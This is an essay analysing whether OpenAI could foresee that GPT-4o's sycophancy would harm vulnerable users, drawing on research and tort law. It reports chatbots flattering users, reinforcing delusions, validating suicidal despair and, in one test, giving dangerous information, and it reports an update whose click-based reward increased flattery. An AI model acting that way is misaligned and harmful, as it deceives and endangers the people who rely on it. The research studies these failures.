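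The researchers had given the models a summary of good therapeutic practice before each test, which greatly improved their answers. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation would not have included that summary, so the replies might well have been worse.

Moore and colleagues also tested five public therapy chatbots, including one from OpenAI's GPT Store and one on Character.AI, each called "Therapist". Overall, the bots answered about half of the messages appropriately. When a user hinted at suicide and asked for dangerous information, the Character.AI bot provided it. The GPT Store bot withheld it but failed to correct a user's delusion of being dead.

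The researchers thought the models encouraged delusions "likely due to their sycophancy". That is plausible, but they did not test it by making the same model more or less agreeable. They also noted that OpenAI's moderation categories related to mental health covered only suicide, self-harm and violence. There would apparently have been no specific category for Michael Lines's message telling ChatGPT that he thought he was the "son of man".

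This was the most direct evidence of foreseeability yet, since the researchers had tested GPT-4o on both delusions and suicidal thoughts. It came out in the month Adam Raine died, so OpenAI had little or no time to act on it before his death. But the test needed only ten messages written by a psychiatrist, so OpenAI could have run something similar months earlier.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

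OpenAI described its testing in two posts about the GPT‑4o update it withdrew in April 2025. It published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and a longer explanation on May 2.

When OpenAI trains an update, it scores the model's answers on several things, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update included a reward based on users' clicks, as well as changes meant to make better use of memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the score that "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that rewarding clicks had probably made the model more likely to agree with users. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

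Most checks before release went well. Automated tests of skills and behavior generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests included questions about suicide and health but focused on deliberate misuse.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

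OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but that work was not yet part of the process. OpenAI therefore had to choose whether to act on some testers' unease or on users' approval, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI.

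The most useful admission for the plaintiffs may be OpenAI's statement that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". People at the company therefore recognized the problem before the update, and perhaps before Adam Raine died. OpenAI did not say in the post when those discussions began or whether anyone had considered the risk of suicide or psychosis. The plaintiffs' lawyers will presumably look for the answers in internal records.

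The same post also helps the defense. OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" to an extent it had not seen a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus. This is believable as a description of the company's priorities, but harder to accept as a claim about what it could have expected, because in its August 2024 system card OpenAI had already reported signs of attachment and promised to study them.

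On April 29, OpenAI wrote that sycophantic conversations could "cause distress". By May 2 it was writing more specifically about the danger, citing mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and hold back a model over bad behavior even when users liked it.

Withdrawing the update probably did not fix how GPT-4o responded to delusions. Moore's team had found that a version about five months older than the update already handled delusional messages badly. Kristie Carrier and other plaintiffs whose relatives died that summer can therefore argue that the version OpenAI restored had a similar weakness.

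### What was public before each injury

| Date | Publication | Danger described | Evidence | OpenAI's connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Perez and colleagues | Flattery | Multiple-choice tests | Could have read it |
| August 2023 | Østergaard's first editorial | Delusions in people prone to psychosis | A hypothesis, with no verified cases | Could have read it |
| October 2023 | Sharma and colleagues | Flattery | Tests of five chatbots | Its models were tested, with its help |
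| August 2024 | GPT-4o system card, by OpenAI | Attachment and dependence | Observations during testing | Wrote it |
| November 2024 | Williams and colleagues | Harmful encouragement of vulnerable users | Training with simulated users | Could have read it |
| April 2025 | Moore and colleagues | Encouragement of delusions and suicidal thinking | Ten messages, with therapists for comparison | GPT-4o was tested |
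| April 29 and May 2, 2025 | Two posts by OpenAI | Flattery, with risks to mental health | Its own failed update | Wrote them |

Megan Garcia had the least published research to rely on. When her son died in February 2024, only the first three of these publications existed, and none of them reported a test of Character.AI.

Michael Lines attempted suicide at the end of March 2025, and Adam Raine died less than two weeks later. By then the system card and Williams's experiment were also public. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI should have connected its models' flattery, some users' growing attachment to them, and a psychiatrist's warning about delusions. But no one had yet published a test showing GPT-4o encouraging a delusional user, except possibly Moore's team in the days before Raine's death.

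The families of people who died from June 2025 onward can use the whole list.

### Tests since the update

In the summer of 2025, Østergaard returned to his hypothesis in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), this time with the subtitle's "emerging cases". Users, relatives and journalists had been writing to him about long chat sessions that turned unusual ideas into firm false beliefs. He called for experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees.

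He also ran a small test for *Chatbots and delusions*, in which he opened a ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least mildly manic. The chatbot matched his excitement, helped him write a flirtatious message to a waitress, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. When he told it the purpose of the conversation, it readily explained what had been wrong with its replies.

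Østergaard acknowledged that this was one conversation and that he might have led the chatbot on. It is still worth comparing with Moore's results, in which the models handled mania almost perfectly. Moore's team judged one reply to an obvious symptom, whereas Østergaard let his symptoms build up over a conversation. Yeung's team simulated users whose thinking became steadily more delusional. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, the chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the users expressed subtly. A company that tests only blatant messages could easily overestimate its model's safety.

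In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) quote the letter in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages.

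Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, worked out how agreement alone might produce a delusion. They simulated a perfectly logical user who starts out unsure whether a claim is true. In each of 100 rounds, she says which way she leans, the chatbot gives her a piece of evidence, and she adjusts her belief. An impartial chatbot picks a true item at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has expressed, even if it has to make something up.

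With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99 percent certain of something false. The risk rose measurably when as few as one reply in ten was sycophantic, and when every reply was sycophantic, half of the users ended up deluded. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users about sycophancy had a similarly limited effect.

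The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but it involved no people. Chandra and colleagues connect the mechanism to real cases such as Allan Brooks, who became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery and was one of the plaintiffs who sued in November 2025. His belief resembles the planet-saving plan that Østergaard had imagined two years before. They also cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 50 to 70 percent of replies across a range of leading models.

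ChatGPT still had trouble with delusions in the largest of these tests to use invented messages, which Elaine Shen and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry* on March 25, 2026. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make to ChatGPT and compared the replies with those to 79 ordinary statements, according to The Washington Times (2026). All three versions they tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies.

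The free version of ChatGPT did worst. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* that it was 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately to the psychotic statements, apparently compared with the ordinary ones. GPT-5 did better, although its range of uncertainty overlapped with the free version's. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* notes that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, and so perhaps more likely to depend on the free version.

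These figures show that the weakness persisted for some time after the April 2025 update. They do not describe ChatGPT as of December 2026, because OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5. The percentages are also hard to compare, because the tests measure different failures, such as dropping a correct answer under pressure or agreeing with a delusion.

Newer tests try to resemble the conversations in the lawsuits more closely. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) created DelusionEval, which places a model partway through a real conversation with someone who reported being harmed and examines how it responds to the next message. A company can now test a new model on conversations like these before releasing it.

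## When does a published finding count as the company's knowledge?

Courts hold companies responsible for some dangers that nobody on their staff had noticed, though the law doesn't expect a company to read everything. The families may therefore not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI read the research.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what people at the company were aware of. The law also attributes constructive knowledge to a defendant, meaning what it would have learned through reasonable inquiry. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court described constructive knowledge as covering information that was "reasonably available or obtainable" and should have alerted a prudent person to act.

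To prove that OpenAI had actual knowledge of Sharma's 2023 paper on sycophancy, the plaintiffs would want something like an email in which an employee discussed it. OpenAI had given the researchers access to its models, but that doesn't prove anyone at the company read the results. To prove constructive knowledge, the plaintiffs only have to show that a competent company in OpenAI's position would have come across the paper and seen what it meant for ChatGPT.

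OpenAI's own records, such as the flags its moderation software allegedly put on Adam Raine's messages, are harder to classify. If no employee looked at them, it is hard to say that anyone at the company actually knew about him. But they are good evidence of constructive knowledge if a reasonable company would have looked at them.

Simple software could have counted each user's flagged messages and detected a sharp increase, even if, as OpenAI can argue, no staff could read those of 500 million weekly users. According to Edelson PC's complaint for the Raines, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

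### The expert standard

*Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) became the leading case on what a manufacturer should know. Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestos disease disabled him in 1969. He sued the manufacturers for failing to warn him and died before the trial. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict against them.

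The court expected a manufacturer to have "the knowledge and skill of an expert". The manufacturer must keep up with the science on its product, and the law presumes that it knows what it would have learned by doing so. It must also test the product, doing more research when the dangers are more serious, and may not wait for others to "sound the hue and cry".

The manufacturers did badly by this standard. One witness testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935. The manufacturers' own expert agreed that by the 1930s it was common knowledge that inhaling the dust caused disease.

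The manufacturers also relied on a 1945 survey of insulation workers in navy shipyards, which had found only three cases of the disease and described the work as relatively safe. But 95 percent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to 25 years to appear. The researchers had recommended ventilation and respirators anyway. None of the manufacturers had ever tested what their insulation did to the people who installed it.

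A test that stops before the harm normally develops is not very reassuring, and the Raines make a similar complaint about OpenAI's reliance on single-prompt tests. Under *Borel*, they can argue that OpenAI should have known in 2024 what longer test conversations would have shown.

*Borel* applied Texas law, so a judge in San Francisco may find it persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. The evidence about asbestos was also far stronger. Doctors had been diagnosing sick workers for decades, whereas the chatbot research of early 2025 consisted mostly of laboratory tests, simulated users and one psychiatrist's hypothesis.

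It is also unclear which field a chatbot maker must be an expert in. OpenAI could argue that its staff follow machine learning research, whereas Østergaard published his warning in a psychiatry journal. But according to a legal treatise quoted in *Feldman*, a manufacturer must follow discoveries "touching his product", which suggests that the subject of the research matters more than where it appears. Østergaard's editorial was about chatbots, and one of his imaginary patients was using ChatGPT, so anyone searching psychiatric journals for the product's name could have found it.

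### What was "known or knowable"

California adopted its own rule in another asbestos case. Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard, said he had developed lung disease from working near people removing and installing insulation. He sued under strict liability and argued that it therefore didn't matter what the manufacturers could have known.

In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that even under strict liability, a manufacturer has to warn only of risks that were "known or knowable" when it made and distributed the product. Manufacturers may therefore present state-of-the-art evidence, meaning evidence that the science of the time could not have revealed the risk.

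That brings strict liability close to negligence, but the court gave an example of how they differ. A manufacturer might escape a negligence claim if it reasonably trusts its own tests, which show no danger, even though other scientists have found one. It would still be strictly liable for failing to warn, because the scientific community knew of the danger. Good results from OpenAI's own tests would help it more against negligence than against strict liability.

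The strict liability test also has an advantage for OpenAI, because it refers to the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge", and one new paper rarely meets that standard. In negligence, by contrast, an internal memo could be enough to prove that the company knew of a danger unknown to outside scientists. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the two kinds of warning claim often differed little in practice, since either way the plaintiff must prove that the manufacturer knew or should have known of the danger.

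New Jersey had briefly gone much further. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), asbestos companies said that until the 1960s nobody knew that the lower concentrations of dust found outside textile mills were dangerous. The state's supreme court assumed for the sake of argument that this was true and still refused to allow the defense. It reasoned that the product had been unsafe and that the companies and their customers should bear the cost instead of the victims.

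The court also doubted that a jury could decide what was knowable. It defined a danger as knowable if a scientist could have discovered it with the research and tests then available, even if no scientist had. What scientists can discover depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so a company that spent too little could benefit from ignorance it had helped to create.

Two years later, in *Feldman*, the same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. It wrote that warning people that a product may have an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". But it made the defendant prove that the information had been unavailable, whereas in California the plaintiff has to prove that the risk was known or knowable.

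*Beshada* would therefore not prevent OpenAI from presenting state-of-the-art evidence in San Francisco. Its point about research spending is still fair, particularly for chatbots, because outside researchers depend on volunteers and invented users to study long conversations, while OpenAI stores its users' actual conversations.

### The European defense

European law also excuses manufacturers for undiscoverable defects, but on stricter terms. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 made them liable without proof of carelessness. A manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

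Britain's version referred instead to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued, arguing that this would excuse companies that were no more careful than their competitors. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), decided in 1997, the European Court of Justice held that the test was objective. It covered the most advanced knowledge, regardless of normal industry practice, provided that knowledge was accessible when the product went into circulation. Britain won because the Commission had not shown that British courts would interpret their law differently.

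To explain accessibility, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, said a European manufacturer could be expected to know of an American study in an international English-language journal, but hardly of research published in Chinese in a local journal that did not circulate outside Manchuria. He also thought a single dissenting scientist could be enough to make a risk foreseeable, although the court did not adopt that remark.

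On that view, Østergaard's editorial would count against a chatbot maker because it was published in English in an international journal, even though it had few early readers. Under California's "generally recognized" standard, the editorial alone would probably not be enough.

A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and it covers medically recognized psychological harm. Manufacturers can still use the knowledge defense, although member states may restrict it in some circumstances. A manufacturer must now show that the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as the product was under its control, which includes the ability to supply updates. A company running a chatbot on its own servers therefore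 couldn't rely on what scientists knew at launch if they learned more afterward.

The directive won't apply to the American suits, but it addresses a problem that California courts have yet to settle for chatbots. Under *Anderson*, courts measure a manufacturer's knowledge at the time of "manufacture and distribution", which is easy to identify for a product like insulation. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept changing it while people used it. Plaintiffs will presumably argue that the company was distributing it every day, while OpenAI may prefer to measure its knowledge at the release of each version.

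### Preliminary and simulated findings

Much of the early research on chatbots was tentative, and California has no fixed rule on how much evidence makes a risk knowable. Wilma Carlin sued the drug company Upjohn over injuries she attributed to Halcion, a sleeping pill. Upjohn argued that strict liability would force drug makers to warn of every speculative risk. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), the Supreme Court of California allowed her claim but required the risk to be "more than merely speculative or conjectural". The court said the jury might have to consider what "a reasonable scientist operating in good faith" should have known.

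The court was partly concerned that doctors would stop paying attention if they received too many warnings. But it didn't demand final proof. It noted that federal rules required a drug label to mention a serious hazard once there was reasonable evidence of an association, even before anyone had proved that the drug was the cause.

*Feldman* has the closest parallel to the chatbot research. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth turned gray after her father, a doctor, gave her Declomycin, one of the tetracycline antibiotics, when she was small. Researchers had reported in 1956 that tetracycline accumulated in the growing teeth of mice. In 1959 another researcher found dark stains on the teeth of 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses.

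The plaintiff's expert thought the manufacturer, Lederle, should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert replied that the reports on humans before 1962 involved only sick children on huge doses, and that only controlled studies could have settled the question. The court left the question of Lederle's knowledge in those earlier years to a new jury. But it cited a case in which preliminary findings by two leading researchers were enough to require a warning about smoking while taking the birth-control pill. It also thought a substantial number of complaints from doctors or consumers could be enough.

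Williams's experiment used simulated users and other companies' models. A jury could reasonably decide that it was too artificial to require a warning to the public, as it might with a study on mice.

A published finding could still be a reason to run a test. Lederle's expert pointed out that a child's permanent teeth would have taken two and a half years to come through, but OpenAI could have tried a few hundred invented conversations on GPT-4o within days. If a reasonable company would have done that, *Borel* suggests that a court can treat OpenAI as if it knew what the test would have shown. The plaintiffs would then need evidence of the likely result, such as Moore's finding that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o handled delusional messages badly.

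Theoretical models are weaker evidence. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that invented legal citations are a "foreseeable engineering risk". They built a highly simplified model of how a chatbot chooses its next words, in which the output switches from sound legal analysis to fabrication at a point they can calculate. But they chose the numbers that represented true and false content themselves, so their calculation shows how such a switch could happen, but not how often it happens in a real chatbot. A lawyer who wants to prove that fabricated citations are foreseeable would do better to point to the court cases in which they have already appeared.

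### Research as proof of notice

The hearsay rule generally bars statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that they are true, but not when a party offers them to show that someone was warned. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are failing, and she later hits someone. A passenger who heard the mechanic can repeat the remark in court to show that the driver had been warned. To prove that the brakes were failing, the injured person would normally need other evidence, such as the mechanic's own testimony.

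A family could therefore offer Moore's paper to show what OpenAI could have learned in April 2025, without first proving that the paper's scores were accurate. The judge could instruct the jury to use it only for that purpose. To prove that GPT-4o reinforces delusions, the family would usually call an expert, whom OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine.

A defendant's own statements are an exception, because the other side can use them to prove that their contents are true. In the Raines' case, a jury could therefore treat OpenAI's May 2025 post as evidence that the company was already discussing sycophancy while Adam was alive, even though the post came too late to warn anyone. OpenAI may try to exclude the passages about improvements under a separate rule on later safety fixes.

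### How precisely must the company have foreseen the harm?

Shortly after midnight on November 2, 1974, Charles Bigbee was in a phone booth outside a liquor store in Inglewood, California, when a drunk driver veered off the road toward him. He saw the car coming and tried to leave, but the door allegedly jammed. The companies responsible for the booth said the accident was unforeseeable.

In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), the Supreme Court of California sent the question of foreseeability to a jury. A plaintiff has to show that "the general character of the event or harm" was foreseeable, but not that anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. The harm need not have been probable, as long as a reasonably thoughtful person would have taken the possibility into account. Another car had hit a phone booth in the same place 20 months earlier, and the companies had then put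 up steel posts on the parking-lot side but none facing the road.

Under *Bigbee*, the plaintiffs don't have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the particular sequence of events in which a boy who wanted help with geometry came to confide in ChatGPT and then died. But they can't describe the harm as vaguely as they like. The court's example of the right level of detail was "being struck by a car while standing in a phone booth", which is much more specific than "a user comes to harm after talking to a chatbot". A fairer equivalent might be that a chatbot affirms a disturbed person's delusion or wish to die, and the person acts on it.

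Described that way, the harm is close to what Moore tested and further from what Sharma tested. Sharma's paper may therefore help the plaintiffs more when the judge considers duty, which *Ballard v. Uribe* treats as the more general question, than when the jury considers what OpenAI should have done about GPT-4o.

Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI is also a rough counterpart to the earlier crash in *Bigbee*. She sued in October 2024, almost six months before Adam Raine died, over the death of another teenager who had grown attached to a chatbot. OpenAI can argue that this was an unproven allegation about a competitor's product, and that the attachment was romantic. But it was still a public report that a vulnerable boy had died after confiding in a chatbot, and OpenAI had written about emotional reliance in its system card two months before the lawsuit.

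Justice Kroninger dissented from the part of *Bigbee* about where the booth stood. He wrote that cars can leave any road and that the phone company was in no better position than anyone else to foresee this crash. He thought the company could have done nothing about the location except remove the booth. These points do little to help OpenAI, because it had far more information about its users' conversations than the users or their families did, and it could change the model without withdrawing ChatGPT.

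### Hindsight

Jurors in these cases will know from the start that someone died, which could make the earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some people to imagine a hearing on whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent thought it should. Others considered much the same evidence as jurors after a flood, and 57 percent found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A third group did the same after receiving an instruction meant to counter hindsight, and 56 percent found negligence.

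Warning jurors about hindsight bias made almost no difference in the flood experiment, which is discouraging for judges who hope to correct the bias that way. Rachlinski argued in 1998 that courts can limit it by relying on standards that existed before the accident, such as industry customs. Dated documents offer a similar protection. The jurors in the experiment had to estimate a probability, and knowing about the flood could easily raise their estimate. Hindsight can't change the date of Østergaard's editorial or the fact that Sharma's paper didn't test GPT-4o.

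I'd expect some bias to get in through the choice of documents, however.

A plaintiff's lawyer can search thousands of papers for the few that turned out to be right. In 2024, safety staff had to divide their attention between those papers and research on bioweapons, cyberattacks, election interference and much else, most of which no jury will see. OpenAI would be wise to show the jury what else its safety staff were reading then and how serious the other risks looked.

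### April 11 and August 5, 2025

Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, and Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself on August 5. Raine and Soelberg had both used GPT-4o, but OpenAI had much more reason to expect harm by August.

By April 11, an expert in the field would have known about flattery and about some users' attachment to GPT-4o. OpenAI had also already written rules for conversations with suicidal people. The warnings about more serious harm were still based on a hypothesis and a simulation, and Moore's paper came too late to have made much difference.

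Adam was not delusional, as far as the complaint shows, so Østergaard's warning is of limited use to his parents. The more relevant danger was that ChatGPT would validate despair. Edelson PC alleges that when Adam said life was meaningless, ChatGPT told him, "[t]hat mindset makes sense in its own dark way." By then, little published evidence showed that GPT-4o validated despair in suicidal users.

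The Raines would therefore struggle to win on publications alone. Their better argument is that OpenAI knew enough that it should have tested how its chatbot handled long conversations with suicidal users, and that it would have found the problem if it had. They could also use the flagged messages, which concerned Adam himself, and whatever the company's records show about its earlier discussions of sycophancy.

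OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the sycophancy problem 14 weeks before August 5 and had linked it to mental health. By August 5, Moore's results for delusional messages had been available for about as long, and journalists were reporting on users who had developed delusions. The two estates can rely on actual knowledge for much of this, because OpenAI wrote the acknowledgment.

OpenAI's best reply is that it had withdrawn the faulty update, although Moore's results weaken that argument. The company had also promised in May to start testing for sycophancy before each release. If it did so that summer, its test results could be the most important documents in the Soelberg cases, whichever side they help.

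Soelberg had been talking to ChatGPT for months, so some of his conversations may have taken place before the acknowledgment. *Feldman* suggests how a court might deal with that. Carol Ann Feldman took Lederle's antibiotic Declomycin from 1960 to 1963. Lederle proposed a warning to the federal drug regulator in November 1962 but kept selling the drug without one until December 1963, partly because the regulator wanted more evidence about that drug. The trial judge had considered only what Lederle knew in 1960. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that this was a mistake, and that Lederle would be responsible at least for making the staining worse once it knew.

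A death is an indivisible injury, so Soelberg's estate would have to show that the later conversations contributed to it. His mother's estate faces the further difficulty that most of the research concerned harm to users themselves. It can point out that OpenAI's May post mentioned "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions", and that some of Williams's simulated users wanted to be violent. It can also argue from ordinary experience that a man who believes people are plotting against him may come to suspect the person he lives with.

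## Do chatbot makers owe their users a duty of care?

A jury will consider what OpenAI should have foreseen only if the judge finds that the company owed its users a duty of care. No California judge appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot maker owes that duty. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written after Megan Garcia's case settled, noted that the court in the Raine case had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

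The closest guide is a Los Angeles County Superior Court ruling in the *Social Media Cases*. Young people and their parents alleged that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted children through features such as endless scrolling, leading to depression, eating disorders and self-harm. On October 13, 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims but let the ordinary negligence claim go ahead. Because hers is a trial-court ruling, it doesn't bind Judge Schulman in San Francisco, but he will apply the same state law in another coordinated proceeding.

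### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

A passerby who sees a stranger drowning generally has no legal duty to help. Someone who carelessly knocked the stranger into the water does.

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, Kruger (2021) explained when California law requires someone who did not create a danger to protect others from it. Young athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's governing bodies for failing to protect them. A plaintiff making this kind of claim must first show a special relationship that creates a duty to protect. If the plaintiff does so, the court then considers whether the factors from *Rowland v. Christian* limit that duty.

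The social media companies argued that they had no special relationship with their users. Kuhl didn't need to decide whether they did, because the plaintiffs also alleged that the companies had injured them through their own conduct, and section 1714 already imposes a duty of care for such conduct.

The chatbot suits allege both harmful acts and failures to act. If ChatGPT told a suicidal boy that his despair made sense, that is something OpenAI's own system did. The complaint that OpenAI should have ended the conversation or alerted someone is closer to a failure to rescue. OpenAI has also used this distinction in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

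Sycophancy helps the plaintiffs argue for a duty of care because it is the chatbot's own behavior. A family that can show ChatGPT encouraged a delusion doesn't have to prove that OpenAI was the user's guardian.

### Foreseeability among the Rowland factors

Because California presumes a duty, OpenAI would need Judge Schulman to make an exception. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Vasilenko v. Grace Family Church* (2017), judges use the *Rowland* factors to decide whether a whole category of defendants should be exempt, not to weigh the facts of the particular case. Schulman would therefore be deciding whether to exempt companies that offer chatbots to the public, regardless of what happened to Adam Raine.

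Foreseeability is the most important factor, but a court can find that a harm was foreseeable and still decide that the defendant owed no duty. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman alleged that her husband had caught COVID-19 at work through his employer's carelessness and brought it home to her. The California Supreme Court agreed that this was foreseeable, since public health orders had warned of it. It still refused to recognize a duty, because the burden on employers and the community would have been too great.

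| *Rowland* factor | Kuhl on social media | How it might apply to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Strongly favored a duty | OpenAI's system card and posts help the plaintiffs, but the research record is shorter |
| Certainty of injury | Plaintiffs alleged physical harm as well as distress | A death is certain; a delusion may need medical evidence |
| Closeness of conduct to injury | Features allegedly harmed users directly | Replies went straight to the user, though some victims were other people |
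| Moral blame | Companies had total control over how the platforms worked | OpenAI controls the training, but withdrew its worst update within days |
| Preventing future harm | Liability would probably change the companies' conduct | Much the same |
| Burden on defendants and the community | Companies' objections failed | Probably OpenAI's best argument |
| Insurance | Companies offered no argument | Little public evidence |

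On foreseeability, Kuhl relied on allegations that the companies had been "on notice" through their own research and independent medical studies. The complaint cited over a decade of studies and quoted internal findings, including one that Instagram made body image worse "for one in three teen girls". The chatbot plaintiffs want to use sycophancy research in the same way, to show that harm was foreseeable. But OpenAI's critics have less evidence for the spring of 2025, and no public internal finding that quantifies the harm.

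The companies also told Kuhl that a duty to prevent addiction would have no limit. She found that the cases they cited didn't support this. In one, a gambler had sued a casino for failing to turn him away, but he had not accused it of manipulating him.

OpenAI could make a better case about the burden a duty of care would impose. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and some of them have nobody else to talk to late at night. A company that risks a lawsuit over every clumsy answer might make its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings at all, which could leave those people worse off. The plaintiffs can reply that the law only requires reasonable care. They can also point out that OpenAI voluntarily promised in May 2025 to test for sycophancy before each release, which makes it hard to call that testing an intolerable burden.

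Whether a precaution was reasonable is a question of breach, which is roughly why the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* keeps foreseeability out of the duty analysis. Under the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty, and a judge must justify any exception on grounds of principle or policy. Critics of *Rowland* complain that California judges use its factors to dismiss cases in which the defendant was not careless.

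### Why the product claims failed

Kuhl rejected product liability, writing that it would be "a four-dimensional peg" in "a three-dimensional hole", and gave three reasons. First, a social media platform isn't a physical object or much like one. Second, the usual tests for a defect assume a product with a settled purpose, but a grandmother may use Facebook to see pictures of her grandchildren while a business uses it to find customers. Third, the plaintiffs were really complaining about a course of conduct, in which the companies used algorithms that learned about each child and adapted to keep them watching.

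All of this applies at least as well to ChatGPT. It writes new text for every user, and people use it for help with geometry, cover letters and grief. If Schulman agrees with Kuhl, the families would be left with ordinary negligence claims.

Kuhl also let the plaintiffs pursue a smaller claim that Meta fraudulently concealed its internal research. She dismissed a claim of negligent undertaking over the platforms' weak age checks, because nobody had alleged that the checks increased the danger or that a family had relied on them. Michael Lines, who pleads negligent undertaking against OpenAI, will need to show that its alleged promise to review worrying conversations increased the danger or that someone relied on it.

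Not every judge has followed her on products. A month later, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the parallel federal cases, rejected an all-or-nothing approach and asked whether each challenged feature resembled a physical product. On that basis, she let some product claims proceed, including claims over parental controls and age verification.

### What the *Garcia* judge decided

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida distinguished an app's features from its content. Character.AI had argued that its app was not a product and that the First Amendment barred every claim. In her order of May 21, 2025, Conway took Garcia's allegations as true, as judges must on a motion to dismiss.

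On duty, the judge found the complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the risks. She wrote that by releasing the app to the public, they had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In Florida, the duty analysis is mostly about whether the defendant created a foreseeable risk. A California judge would also have to consider policy, although the plaintiff would start with a presumption in her favor.

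Published research was also relevant to another section of the order. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI, a claim that requires showing that Google actually knew, not just that it should have known. She relied partly on Google's alleged refusal in 2021 to release the founders' earlier chatbot, LaMDA. Google employees had allegedly worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and she explained the danger in her complaint by quoting the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Conway held that these and similar allegations made it plausible that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product.

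That is encouraging for plaintiffs who rely on research, but it is inferred from untested claims. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that the judge could not consider what either company had done since 2021 to fix the problem. Such evidence might have changed the result later in the case.

Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages and the lack of a way to report problems. Goldman, a law professor who has long criticized such suits, calls the distinction "completely nonsensical" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

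His objection is stronger against a sycophancy claim than against a claim about age checks, because making a chatbot less sycophantic requires changing what it tells people, while adding an age check does not.

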